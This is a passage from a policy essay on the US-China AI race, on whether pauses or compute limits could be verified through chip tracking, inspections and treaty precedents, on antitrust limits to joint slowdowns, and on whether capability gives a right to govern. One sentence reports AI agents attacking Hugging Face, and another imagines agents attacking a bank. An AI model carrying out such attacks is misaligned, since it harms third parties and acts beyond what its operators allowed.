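| Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models (AISI, in NDTV) | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 | Cyber tasks |
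| Top American and Chinese models (Stanford, in War on the Rocks) | 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023 | Scores on the Arena leaderboard |
| Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 8 index points, on average | Combined benchmark scores, whatever the country |

The Arena figure led to reports of near parity, including one by Caixin Global (2026). On the Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Top scores are around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points. With that lead, the top model's answer would win roughly 56% of the votes. Chinese models can come this close on ordinary questions and still be months behind on a programming job that takes all day.

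Even the gaps in months are less exact than they look. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, the 8 points between open and closed models would take about seven months to cover, not four. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that new models appear in jumps, so the length of the gap depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the next frontier model above or below it.

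Comparing release dates can also mislead, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. In June, a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would match Anthropic's Mythos by the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. That would be about six months after Mythos's release in June, but ten months after February, when Anthropic says it began holding the model back. China may have unreleased models too. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, a security expert says the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

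It is also unclear whether the gap is shrinking or growing. AISI's figures show it shrinking. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in June, up from his 2025 estimate of three to six months.

### A twelve-month pause by one side

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and stops improving its models for twelve months, while China carries on at its usual pace. China draws level after seven months and finishes the year five months ahead.

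China might progress at only half its usual pace when it has no better American models to copy. It would then keep up its full pace for the first seven months, while the existing American models were still ahead, and make two and a half months of progress in the remaining five. The United States would finish two and a half months behind. If China slowed to half pace from the start, because it had less to learn from American models as it approached them, it would make six months of progress in the year, and the United States would still be a month ahead.

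Half is an illustrative figure, and nobody has measured the real one. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13–14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. This suggests that copying helps a lot, but it doesn't show how fast Chinese models would improve without it. ChinaTalk calls the effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Drafting includes distillation, buying training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, hearing which research ideas worked, and theft.

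Distillation transfers some abilities much better than others. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a far smaller one, the smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97%. On difficult science questions with four possible answers, it scored only 34%, compared with 72% for R1 and 25% for random guessing. Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute, though it can make the gap several times smaller. An American pause would therefore deprive Chinese developers of important help, but they could still train and experiment on their own.

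American companies are also trying to stop the copying. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers can harvest by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences work, the American lead should grow before any pause begins. A pause would then slow China less, because China would already have lost most of the help it gets from copying.

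A partial slowdown would shorten America's lead over China less than a full stop. The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold advantage in compute gives it a lead of about 13 months, before accounting for copying. If so, giving up half its compute would shorten that lead by a little over three months, since a sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. Holding back finished models for an extra six months might not shorten the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy them. But it wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside the companies. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI on its own without necessarily losing its lead.

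The twelve-month example leaves out how either side would react. China might slow down too if fear of America was driving it, or it might spend more because it saw a chance to win. American researchers might leave for countries without a pause. During the pause, the United States could improve its safety methods and put existing models to use, and afterwards its developers could copy the leading Chinese ones, as those had copied them. The example also treats American companies as one developer.

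It also doesn't establish how much the five months matter. China has trailed by about seven months since 2023 without falling under American control, so at the present rate of progress the United States could probably survive being five months behind. If AI research were moving ten times as fast by then, five months would bring more than four years of progress at today's rate. A one-sided pause therefore loses the least ground if it happens before AI research accelerates, though Amodei would object that researchers learn less about dangerous models by studying the weaker ones available then.

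## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

If the United States and China both paused for twelve months, the American lead would stay at about seven months, provided neither cheated. Each government would want a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement before giving anything up. Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement focus on large training runs, because these use thousands of expensive chips for weeks or months.

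Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a verification design that later studies still build on. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the parameters they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, so that inspectors could confirm that the run produced the saved parameters. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards to stop anyone from collecting thousands of unmonitored ones.

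### From the chip factory to the training run

Verification would begin with each party listing its AI chips and their locations in a registry. New chips are fairly easy to track because their production depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) therefore argues that governments could track every new chip to its data centre, and could halt production if tracking failed. Tracking would become harder if China built a large supply chain of its own, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

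Chips that companies have already bought are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal which building it is in. The data centres Epoch has located house only about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large data centres.

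Inspectors would visit the declared data centres, count the chips, and set up cameras to show whether anyone removes them. According to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), governments could start this immediately if they granted inspectors access. Chips might eventually report their own location. A chip that answers a server's signal within two thousandths of a second can't be more than 300 kilometres from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. But the chip would have to sign its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

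It is harder to establish what the declared chips are doing. One method is to account for their time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. If its operator can show that permitted work used nearly all of them, too few remain for a forbidden run.

Inspectors can test the operator's records by repeating parts of the training. Suppose a record divides a training run into 1,000 stretches, with a copy of the model saved at the end of each. The inspectors pick 20 stretches at random, repeat the training from the saved copy before each one, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. If a fifth of the stretches are false, the chance that all 20 will match is only about 1%.

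For this, the inspectors need a computer that both sides trust, because the developer fears that the inspectors will steal its model and the inspectors fear that the developer will rig the result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists building such computers among the open problems. Arms inspection is easier in this respect, because inspectors can count the warheads on a missile without learning how to build a better one, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters has the model.

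Monitoring devices could reduce this conflict by analysing confidential data without showing it to the inspectors. Some would intercept the traffic between chips, and others would measure the chips' power use and compare it with the declared work. In another design, a secure processor beside each chip would check the chip's memory against the declaration. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect cheats to be able to get round both built-in and external devices until research makes substantial progress.

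A cruder method needs only small changes to existing equipment. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but give the group a very slow connection to everything else. The group could still answer users' questions, since a page of text is only a few kilobytes. It would be little use in a large training run, because chips constantly exchange updates to the whole model during training. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, a full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. Developers are learning to train with less communication, however, so the permitted speed might have to fall over time.

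If none of these methods gives enough assurance, inspectors can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, as MIRI's draft treaty requires. That would work today, but it would also stop all the useful work the chips were doing, and a government that expects to lose the use of its data centres is less likely to sign.

### Hidden data centres and the people who run them

An inspector can't re-run work on chips that nobody has declared. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building of its size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in a sample of satellite images, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container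 with ordinary air conditioning.

Electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Inspectors could look into all of them, along with the smelters and cryptocurrency mines that use power in a similar pattern. But at a tenth of a megawatt there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of other businesses use about as much electricity.

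All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. A government could put one underground or inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Their evidence comes from open research, so intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

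People can reveal activity that satellite images don't show. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use. If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 98%. With 20 people, it would be about 33%. But a state can threaten everyone's family at once, which would lower each person's chance of reporting below 2% and mean that the chances were no longer independent.

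### How much the size of the limit matters

The table assumes that each chip delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in use and draws one kilowatt, including its share of the server's power. At that rate, a chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days. Dividing a training run's total FLOP by that number gives the number of chips a violator would need to finish the run in 100 days.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | What an outsider could notice |
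|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 290 megawatts | A very large data centre, or many smaller ones |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 megawatts | Cooling equipment that shows up in satellite images, unless someone hides it |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 megawatts | A building with cooling like a hospital's |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.3 megawatts | Three shipping containers |

A limit at 10²⁴ is therefore far harder to police than one at 10²⁶. Koopmanschap and Barten find that existing proposals to ban runs above a set size put the ceiling anywhere from 10²⁴ (MIRI's proposal) to 10²⁷, which covers the table's full range.

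A cheat can also use more chips for a shorter time. With 10,000 hidden chips, about the smallest number that satellite images reliably reveal, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 290 days and one of 10²⁴ less than three. An employee might talk or a neighbour might complain about the noise during the longer run, but inspectors would have little time to receive such a tip during the shorter one.

Low limits are harder to enforce even on registered chips. A country might declare a million chips, each of which saves copies of its work as Shavit proposed, and inspectors might examine 100 at random. If a forbidden run used 29,000 of the million, the inspectors would have about a 95% chance of choosing at least one of them. If it used 290, the chance would be 3%, and they would have to examine about 10,000 chips to raise it to 95%. The records of chip time need similar precision. A run of 10²⁴ takes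 less than 3% of what a 10,000-chip data centre can do in 100 days, so an operator who could account for only 95% of that time would not have ruled it out.

Any fixed limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, as in the estimate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Inspectors would then have to look for 290 chips instead of 29,000, and faster chips would reduce the number further. An agreement can lower its limit every year to keep up, but each reduction makes cheating easier to hide. MIRI's proposed restrictions on research would slow algorithmic progress, but they would be even harder to verify than a ban on large computers.

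The length of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Inspectors have a good chance of policing a two-year pause on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, because training an equally capable model would still take about 10²⁵ operations when the pause ended. They have much less chance of policing a ban lasting decades.

A limit on training also wouldn't cover some of the risks people worry about. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face using an existing model, and AI systems can speed up AI research without a new training run. Pacing would be difficult to verify too, because a government would have to measure how fast another country's models were improving. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is still at an early stage, so inspectors might confirm that they had the right model and still misjudge what it can do.

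### Nuclear, biological and missile treaties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, forbids all but five of its members to have nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the others don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories. Counting chips to verify an AI agreement would be similar work. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and the IAEA keeps accounts of both. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Better algorithms won't reduce that amount, but they could cut the number of chips needed to train an AI model of a given ability to a third within a year.

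The NPT's record also shows the danger of checking only what a country declares. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq, a member in apparently good standing, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors request access to undeclared sites and take environmental samples in countries that accept it. An AI agreement would need similar rights from the start, but they would be less useful because environmental samples can reveal uranium enrichment but not a hidden data centre.

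The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. The West learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

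Inspections would have been difficult even if the treaty had allowed them, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon, and a small laboratory can grow a dangerous amount. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. AI developers could raise both objections. The Soviet case also gives little reason to rely on whistleblowers. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, but it took well over a decade for one of them to give the West a detailed account.

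New START, which took effect in 2011, was much easier to check. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. They exchanged lists of their weapons twice a year, gave every missile an identifying number, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. An inspector might choose one missile at a base and count its warheads, on the same principle as examining 100 random chips.

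Missiles suit this method because they are large and few, and one that breaks the rules probably took years to build. A government can use good verification to check whether its rival complies, but verification can't make either government want to stay in a treaty. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 during the war in Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

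### What happens after a breach

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. In the earlier game, government A scored winning alone as 4 and joint restraint as 3. If inspectors catch a breach with probability *d*, and the penalty lowers A's score by *f*, A's expected score from cheating on a partner that complies is 4 − *df*. That is less than 3 only when *f* is more than 1/*d*. If detection is certain, any penalty above 1 is enough, but if inspectors catch only a quarter of breaches, the penalty has to exceed 4, A's entire score for winning alone. Poor detection therefore requires very harsh penalties, and a nuclear power may not believe that anyone would impose them on it.

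Speed of detection also matters, because a model is easy to copy. A country can surrender enriched uranium to inspectors, but once someone has trained a forbidden model, nobody can prove that all the copies are gone. Annual visits would be almost useless against a training run that takes three days. Scher and colleagues therefore want continuous monitoring of declared sites, and note that the IAEA increasingly supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

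North Korea shows that the right to inspect can achieve little by itself. IAEA inspectors noticed in 1992 that its plutonium declarations didn't add up. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and years of sanctions have not made it disarm. With AI, diplomats would have a form of leverage they lacked with North Korea, because a country that loses access to new chips falls further behind each year. Threatening to cut off chips would work on most countries, but not on the one that controls the supply or on one that can make good enough chips for itself. Sabotage, the remedy MAIM relies on, would still be available against those two, but it is dangerous.

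### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have not started to negotiate an agreement that would need verification or enforcement. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments created a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). If a swarm of agents from an American company attacked a Chinese bank, US officials could use the channel to say that nobody had ordered it. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but neither side has to slow its AI development, disclose a training run or admit an inspector.

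Trump didn't want to go further. He told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He objects to openness itself. Devices that kept American models confidential might partly address that objection, but they are among the tools that need the most work.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and their governments described the results differently. Bessent told CNBC both had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", Frudd reports. In the Chinese account, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said more broadly and vaguely that the countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against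 AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control.

Bessent described a joint commitment about war, while the Chinese passage reports what Xi thought both countries should do and doesn't mention the military. The two accounts are compatible, but together they don't establish what China accepted. The White House had not yet released its summary of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says the sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) says the Chinese foreign ministry gave no details or timeline for the plan.

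In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden set a modest precedent by affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's description is right, the Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions but is harder to check. A drone that waits for an operator's permission can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. The word "major" is also ambiguous. A commander might consider sending 200 drones against a supply depot a minor action, and the government under attack might disagree.

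Trump also said that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. But a new American rule restricting China's access to advanced chips took effect on the day they met. If the rule leaves China with fewer chips, inspectors would have fewer to find. The rule may also make China less willing to admit inspectors.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for much longer under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Guterres had wanted them to complete a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of that year. According to *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026), Leo XIV, speaking at the Vatican on 30 October, urged the states to take "concrete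 steps toward banning" the weapons.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a decision to negotiate a treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

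Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks were held under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations, which was approved by a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. Supporters could move the talks there and, as other governments did with landmines in 1997, write a treaty without the opponents. Such a treaty can make a weapon less acceptable, but it wouldn't bind the armies most likely to build autonomous weapons.

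The American position in Geneva also limits what can be concluded from Shenzhen. Within a few days, the United States accepted, by Bessent's account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and opposed starting negotiations on a treaty that could have made human control a legal duty. A government may have good reasons to prefer a promise to a treaty, such as doubts about whether its enemies would comply, but its rivals have the same doubts about whether it will keep the promise.

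### Competition law and joint slowdowns

The companies could slow down without a treaty, but they may need a law before they can agree to do it together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, including agreements between rivals to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. For most others, courts weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A cartel's customers can sue for three times their losses, and executives who take part can go to prison.

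A company may slow down whenever it likes, so Anthropic did not break the rule against competitors agreeing to limit output when it postponed its own training run. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that none of them would begin training before March, a court could see that as such an agreement. Even an informal understanding could count, so the voluntary pause with rival labs that Sam Altman reportedly discussed with his staff would need legal advice. A public offer to pause if two named competitors do the same might need it too, because American authorities have treated some invitations to collude as unlawful in themselves.

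Good intentions aren't much of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies that said racing makes their products unsafe would be making almost the same argument.

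Regulators have also taken action against agreements to slow technology down. In 1969 the US government settled a case in which it had accused the big car makers of jointly delaying equipment to reduce smog. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. Both cases concerned holding back safer technology, whereas an AI slowdown would restrain dangerous development and let safety research continue. That moral difference is important and might influence a court or a prosecutor, but it doesn't exempt an AI agreement from antitrust law.

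Some cooperation carries much less antitrust risk. Companies may share research on how to stop a model from helping make a virus, and may help write technical safety standards, as long as the standards aren't used to exclude a rival or fix prices. They may also lobby the government together for a law that slows them all, so their support for the employees' letter is protected. Exchanging the dates of future training runs is riskier, since competitors could use the information to coordinate. Amodei's embedded evaluators could avoid some of this risk by telling other companies only whether each developer had passed its safety checks.

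Congress could remove most of the difficulty by requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed, so that the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other. Congress could also permit agreements under government supervision. The Defense Production Act already does this in some emergencies, and in 2020 it let medical suppliers coordinate deliveries during the pandemic. The Justice Department can also tell companies by letter, in advance, that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular plan, but a private customer could still sue.

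Some supervision is worth keeping, because three companies that jointly delay their next models can go on charging high prices for the old ones and can describe a small rival that refuses to join as reckless. An exemption limited to one named safety measure, with an expiry date and public records, would make this abuse harder. But it would protect the companies only in the United States. European competition law applies to agreements that affect European customers, and it exempts a restrictive agreement only if, among other conditions, those customers get a fair share of the benefits.

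## Whether superior capability can give a right to govern

An agreement on AI would need a body with the authority to grant exemptions, punish breaches and decide when the limits end. A developer that won the race outright might claim that authority, arguing that it understood the technology best and that nobody could stop it. Leo XIV denies that technical power automatically confers a right to govern, but some philosophers have tied that right to power or knowledge.

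### Three readings of the claim

Suppose a valley depends on a dam, and one engineer understands it far better than anyone else does. The idea that her capability gives her a right to govern can mean three things:

- Capability is sufficient for authority. Her skill alone entitles the engineer to run the dam and to command the people who live below it.
- Capability is one ground among others. Her skill counts in her favour, alongside such things as an election or the residents' consent.
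- Capability is a minimum condition. Nobody who can't operate the dam safely may run it, but being able to operate it doesn't give anyone the job.

Leo's slogan denies only that capability is sufficient.

"Capability" can mean the power to make people obey, knowledge of what they ought to do, or a record of good results. Someone can have one of these without another. For example, a gang can make people obey without knowing what they ought to do.

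A right to govern also has separable parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes the liberty to rule from the power to impose duties. A ruler with the liberty to rule does nothing wrong by giving orders and enforcing them, even if no one has a duty to obey. A legislature with the power to impose duties can set a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and so give drivers a duty to obey it. A full right to rule includes both, along with a claim to obedience. A doctor's diagnosis, by contrast, gives the patient a reason to believe something but doesn't order him to do anything. An argument from capability may establish one of these but not the others.

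### Irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes argued that irresistible power is sufficient for a right to rule, though he thought only God had such power. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan* (1651), he starts from a condition without government, where everyone has a right to everything, including a right to reign over everyone else. People are too evenly matched for anyone to use that right, so for their own safety they give it up and set up a sovereign by common consent. A being with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and Hobbes writes that "the dominion of all men adhereth naturally" to such a being.

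Hobbes holds that God's right to rule comes from his omnipotence, not from having created people or being good to them. He finds the same view in the Book of Job. Job's friends infer from his suffering that he must have sinned, and Job insists that he is innocent. God asks Job where he was when God laid the foundations of the earth, and doesn't accuse him of anything.

Under this argument, no human being has a right to rule. A developer with a large lead wouldn't have one either, because its engineers could walk out, the power company could cut off its electricity, and soldiers could enter its data centres. Even a decisive strategic advantage would meet Hobbes's condition only if nobody could ever overcome it.

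Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract* (1762), denied that force could create a right. If it did, whoever overcame that force would acquire the right, and anyone who could safely disobey would have a right to disobey. Such a right would end when the force ended, so it would add nothing to the force. Rousseau imagines a robber surprising him at the edge of a wood. Rousseau has to hand over his purse, but he would have no duty to do so if he could keep it, even though the robber's pistol "is also a power".

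A right of the strongest would be odd. In the AI race, it would pass to a different developer whenever a new model took the lead, several times a year.

Hobbes can answer that irresistible power never passes to a rival, but the robber is a harder case for him. Even if the robber's pistol could never fail, the victim would have no duty to give up his purse, though he could not keep it. Hobbes could reply that an irresistible robber does no wrong by taking it. Applied to government, that reply would give a ruler a liberty to rule but give nobody a duty to obey, and most people would deny that the robber has even a liberty to take the purse.

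Rousseau also attacks the idea that rulers are superior in kind to their subjects, as a shepherd is to his sheep. He recalls that the emperor Caligula concluded that either kings were gods or their subjects were beasts. People who regard humanity as a boot loader for something more intelligent reason similarly. Aristotle had held that some people are born to be slaves. Rousseau replies that Aristotle "took the effect for the cause", because people who grow up in chains lose even the desire to escape. A population that let somebody else make all its decisions for thirty years might become unable to govern itself, but that inability would be a poor reason to continue the arrangement that caused it.

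### What counts as consent

Rousseau concludes that all legitimate authority rests on agreement. If he means each person's actual consent, few governments have legitimate authority, because hardly anyone has been asked. In 1690, John Locke had already tried to avoid this problem by arguing that people can give tacit consent to a government by staying in its territory and enjoying its protection.

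David Hume argued that people who can't easily leave a country don't consent to its government by staying, just as a man carried aboard a ship against his will doesn't consent to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher A. John Simmons held that an act counts as tacit consent only if everyone understands that it does, it is clear how to give or refuse consent, and refusing is neither difficult nor too harmful. A patient whose only local hospital runs on one company's AI models doesn't consent to the company's authority by seeking treatment, since he could die without it.

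The person who asks for consent may need some standing to ask. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it. Lea Brilmayer changes the example by having a window washer make the same proposal, and the members' silence then commits them to nothing. A company that announced new rules for a country and took the lack of protest for agreement would be in the window washer's position.

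Strict consent theory also has a serious problem, because it lets anyone escape the authority of a perfectly just state by withholding agreement, even out of selfishness. That is a reason to look for other grounds of authority, such as knowledge. Rousseau concludes that authority rests on agreement because he has ruled out nature and force, but he hasn't shown that knowledge gives no one authority. A sailor can refuse to obey a robber and still think the crew should obey someone who can navigate.

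### Ruling as a skill

In Book VI of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a ship whose captain is taller and stronger than any of the crew but slightly deaf, short-sighted and a poor navigator. The sailors fight over the helm, though none of them has learned navigation, and they are ready to kill anyone who thinks it can be taught. They dismiss the one man who studies the stars, winds and seasons as a useless star-gazer. Socrates argues that ruling is a skill, which neither strength nor popularity provides. He adds that people who need a government should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a doctor.

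Plato's comparison of a ruler to a navigator works better for means than for ends. A navigator knows how to reach Syracuse, but not whether the passengers should want to go there. Plato would answer that true philosophers know this too, because they understand goodness and justice and can make laws that fit them. If nobody has such knowledge, or nobody can show that they have it, the comparison gives passengers a reason to hire a navigator but not to obey one. Plato's example of the doctor is also awkward for him, because a patient may refuse treatment or see someone else.

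Plato doesn't think knowledge alone qualifies someone to rule. His rulers must also match other people in experience and virtue. They must be truthful, just, brave and free of greed, and nobody should entrust the state to them until age and education have matured them. He thinks character matters more in gifted people, because they become "pre-eminently bad" when badly educated, while weak natures do neither great good nor great harm. On this view, a company's technical brilliance would be a reason to examine its owners' character more closely.

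At the end of his chapter on God's kingdom, Hobbes writes that the only science rulers need is that of natural justice, and that Plato was wrong to require them to study mathematics.

### Obeying in order to act better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offered an argument from capability that does not require rulers to be perfect. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an authority is normally legitimate if people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by judging for themselves. This is the normal justification thesis, part of a wider theory called the service conception because it holds that an authority has to serve the people it commands.

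An authority should base its orders on reasons that its subjects have anyway. People already have reason to pay a fair share towards roads and schools, for example, and a tax office helps them by settling how much that is. The orders then replace the subjects' own weighing of those reasons. A taxpayer who sends in whatever he considers fair has not accepted the tax office's authority, even if the amount happens to be right.

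Raz thought that the ability to secure coordination was a major factor in political authority, perhaps the main one, so de facto power has a legitimate role. An average ministry that drivers obey can save lives by choosing which side of the road they drive on, which a committee of brilliant traffic engineers can't do if drivers ignore it. Power is still not sufficient, because the ministry's authority comes from what its power does for the drivers.

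Authority of this kind varies with the person and the subject. When a government bans a drug, it may have authority over most people because it knows more about medicines than they do, but not over a pharmacologist who knows more than the government. Raz therefore doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

### Ninety right answers against seventy

Suppose a business owner has to make 100 yes-or-no decisions. She would get 70 right on her own, her adviser would get 90 right, and his mistakes are unrelated to hers. They would disagree on 34 decisions, and he would be right on 27 of those. The table shows what happens under four ways of using his advice. The fourth way assumes that five of his ten mistakes are so obvious that she notices them.

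| What the owner does | Decisions she gets right |
|---|---|
| Judges alone | 70 |
| Tosses a coin whenever they disagree | 80 |
| Always follows the adviser | 90 |
| Follows him except when he makes an obvious mistake | 95 |

Splitting the difference with the adviser gives her ten fewer right answers than obeying him, which is why Raz wants orders to replace her judgement. Some critics reply that it is irrational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz's answer is close to the rule in the last row, that she should overrule the adviser only when he is clearly wrong, for example because he has misplaced a decimal point. Reopening every close decision would take her back towards 70 right answers.

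Counting right answers treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a woman makes thirty mistakes that cost her $1,000 each, and a man deciding for her would make ten that cost her $5,000 each, she loses $30,000 by judging alone and $50,000 by obeying him.

A public decision also requires comparing the expert with citizens voting together, because an expert who outperforms every individual citizen may not outperform the group. If nine people who are each right 70% of the time vote on a yes-or-no decision, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. With 25 people, it is right about 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet published the mathematics behind this in 1785. Real voters read the same newspapers and share the same prejudices, so their mistakes are far from independent and the benefit is smaller.

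#### Who certifies the ninety

Someone has to establish that the adviser is right 90 times in 100. This is fairly easy if he predicts next month's sales, because the sales figures will come in. It is much harder if he recommends a war or a new school system, because people disagree about what would count as success.

If the owner marks the adviser by her own judgement, he seems right only 66 times, because they agree only 66 times. An adviser who always agrees with her seems right every time, although he is actually right only 70 times. Her method would lead her to replace a good adviser with a flatterer. Plato describes much the same mistake when he compares popular teachers to the keeper of a great beast, who learns which sounds soothe it and calls whatever it likes good.

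Short records can mislead her too. If an adviser is no better than she is, he still has about a one in seven chance of getting at least nine of his first ten decisions right. If she tries twenty such advisers, about three will look excellent.

Raz's theory requires people to be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. Placani criticises the theory for this requirement in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is hardest to meet where it matters most, because the further an authority's abilities exceed its subjects', the less able they are to check its work. They can ask a second expert, but then they need a reason to trust that one. Published predictions are better evidence, because anyone can later compare them with events without having to follow the expert's reasoning.

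#### Whether the skill carries over

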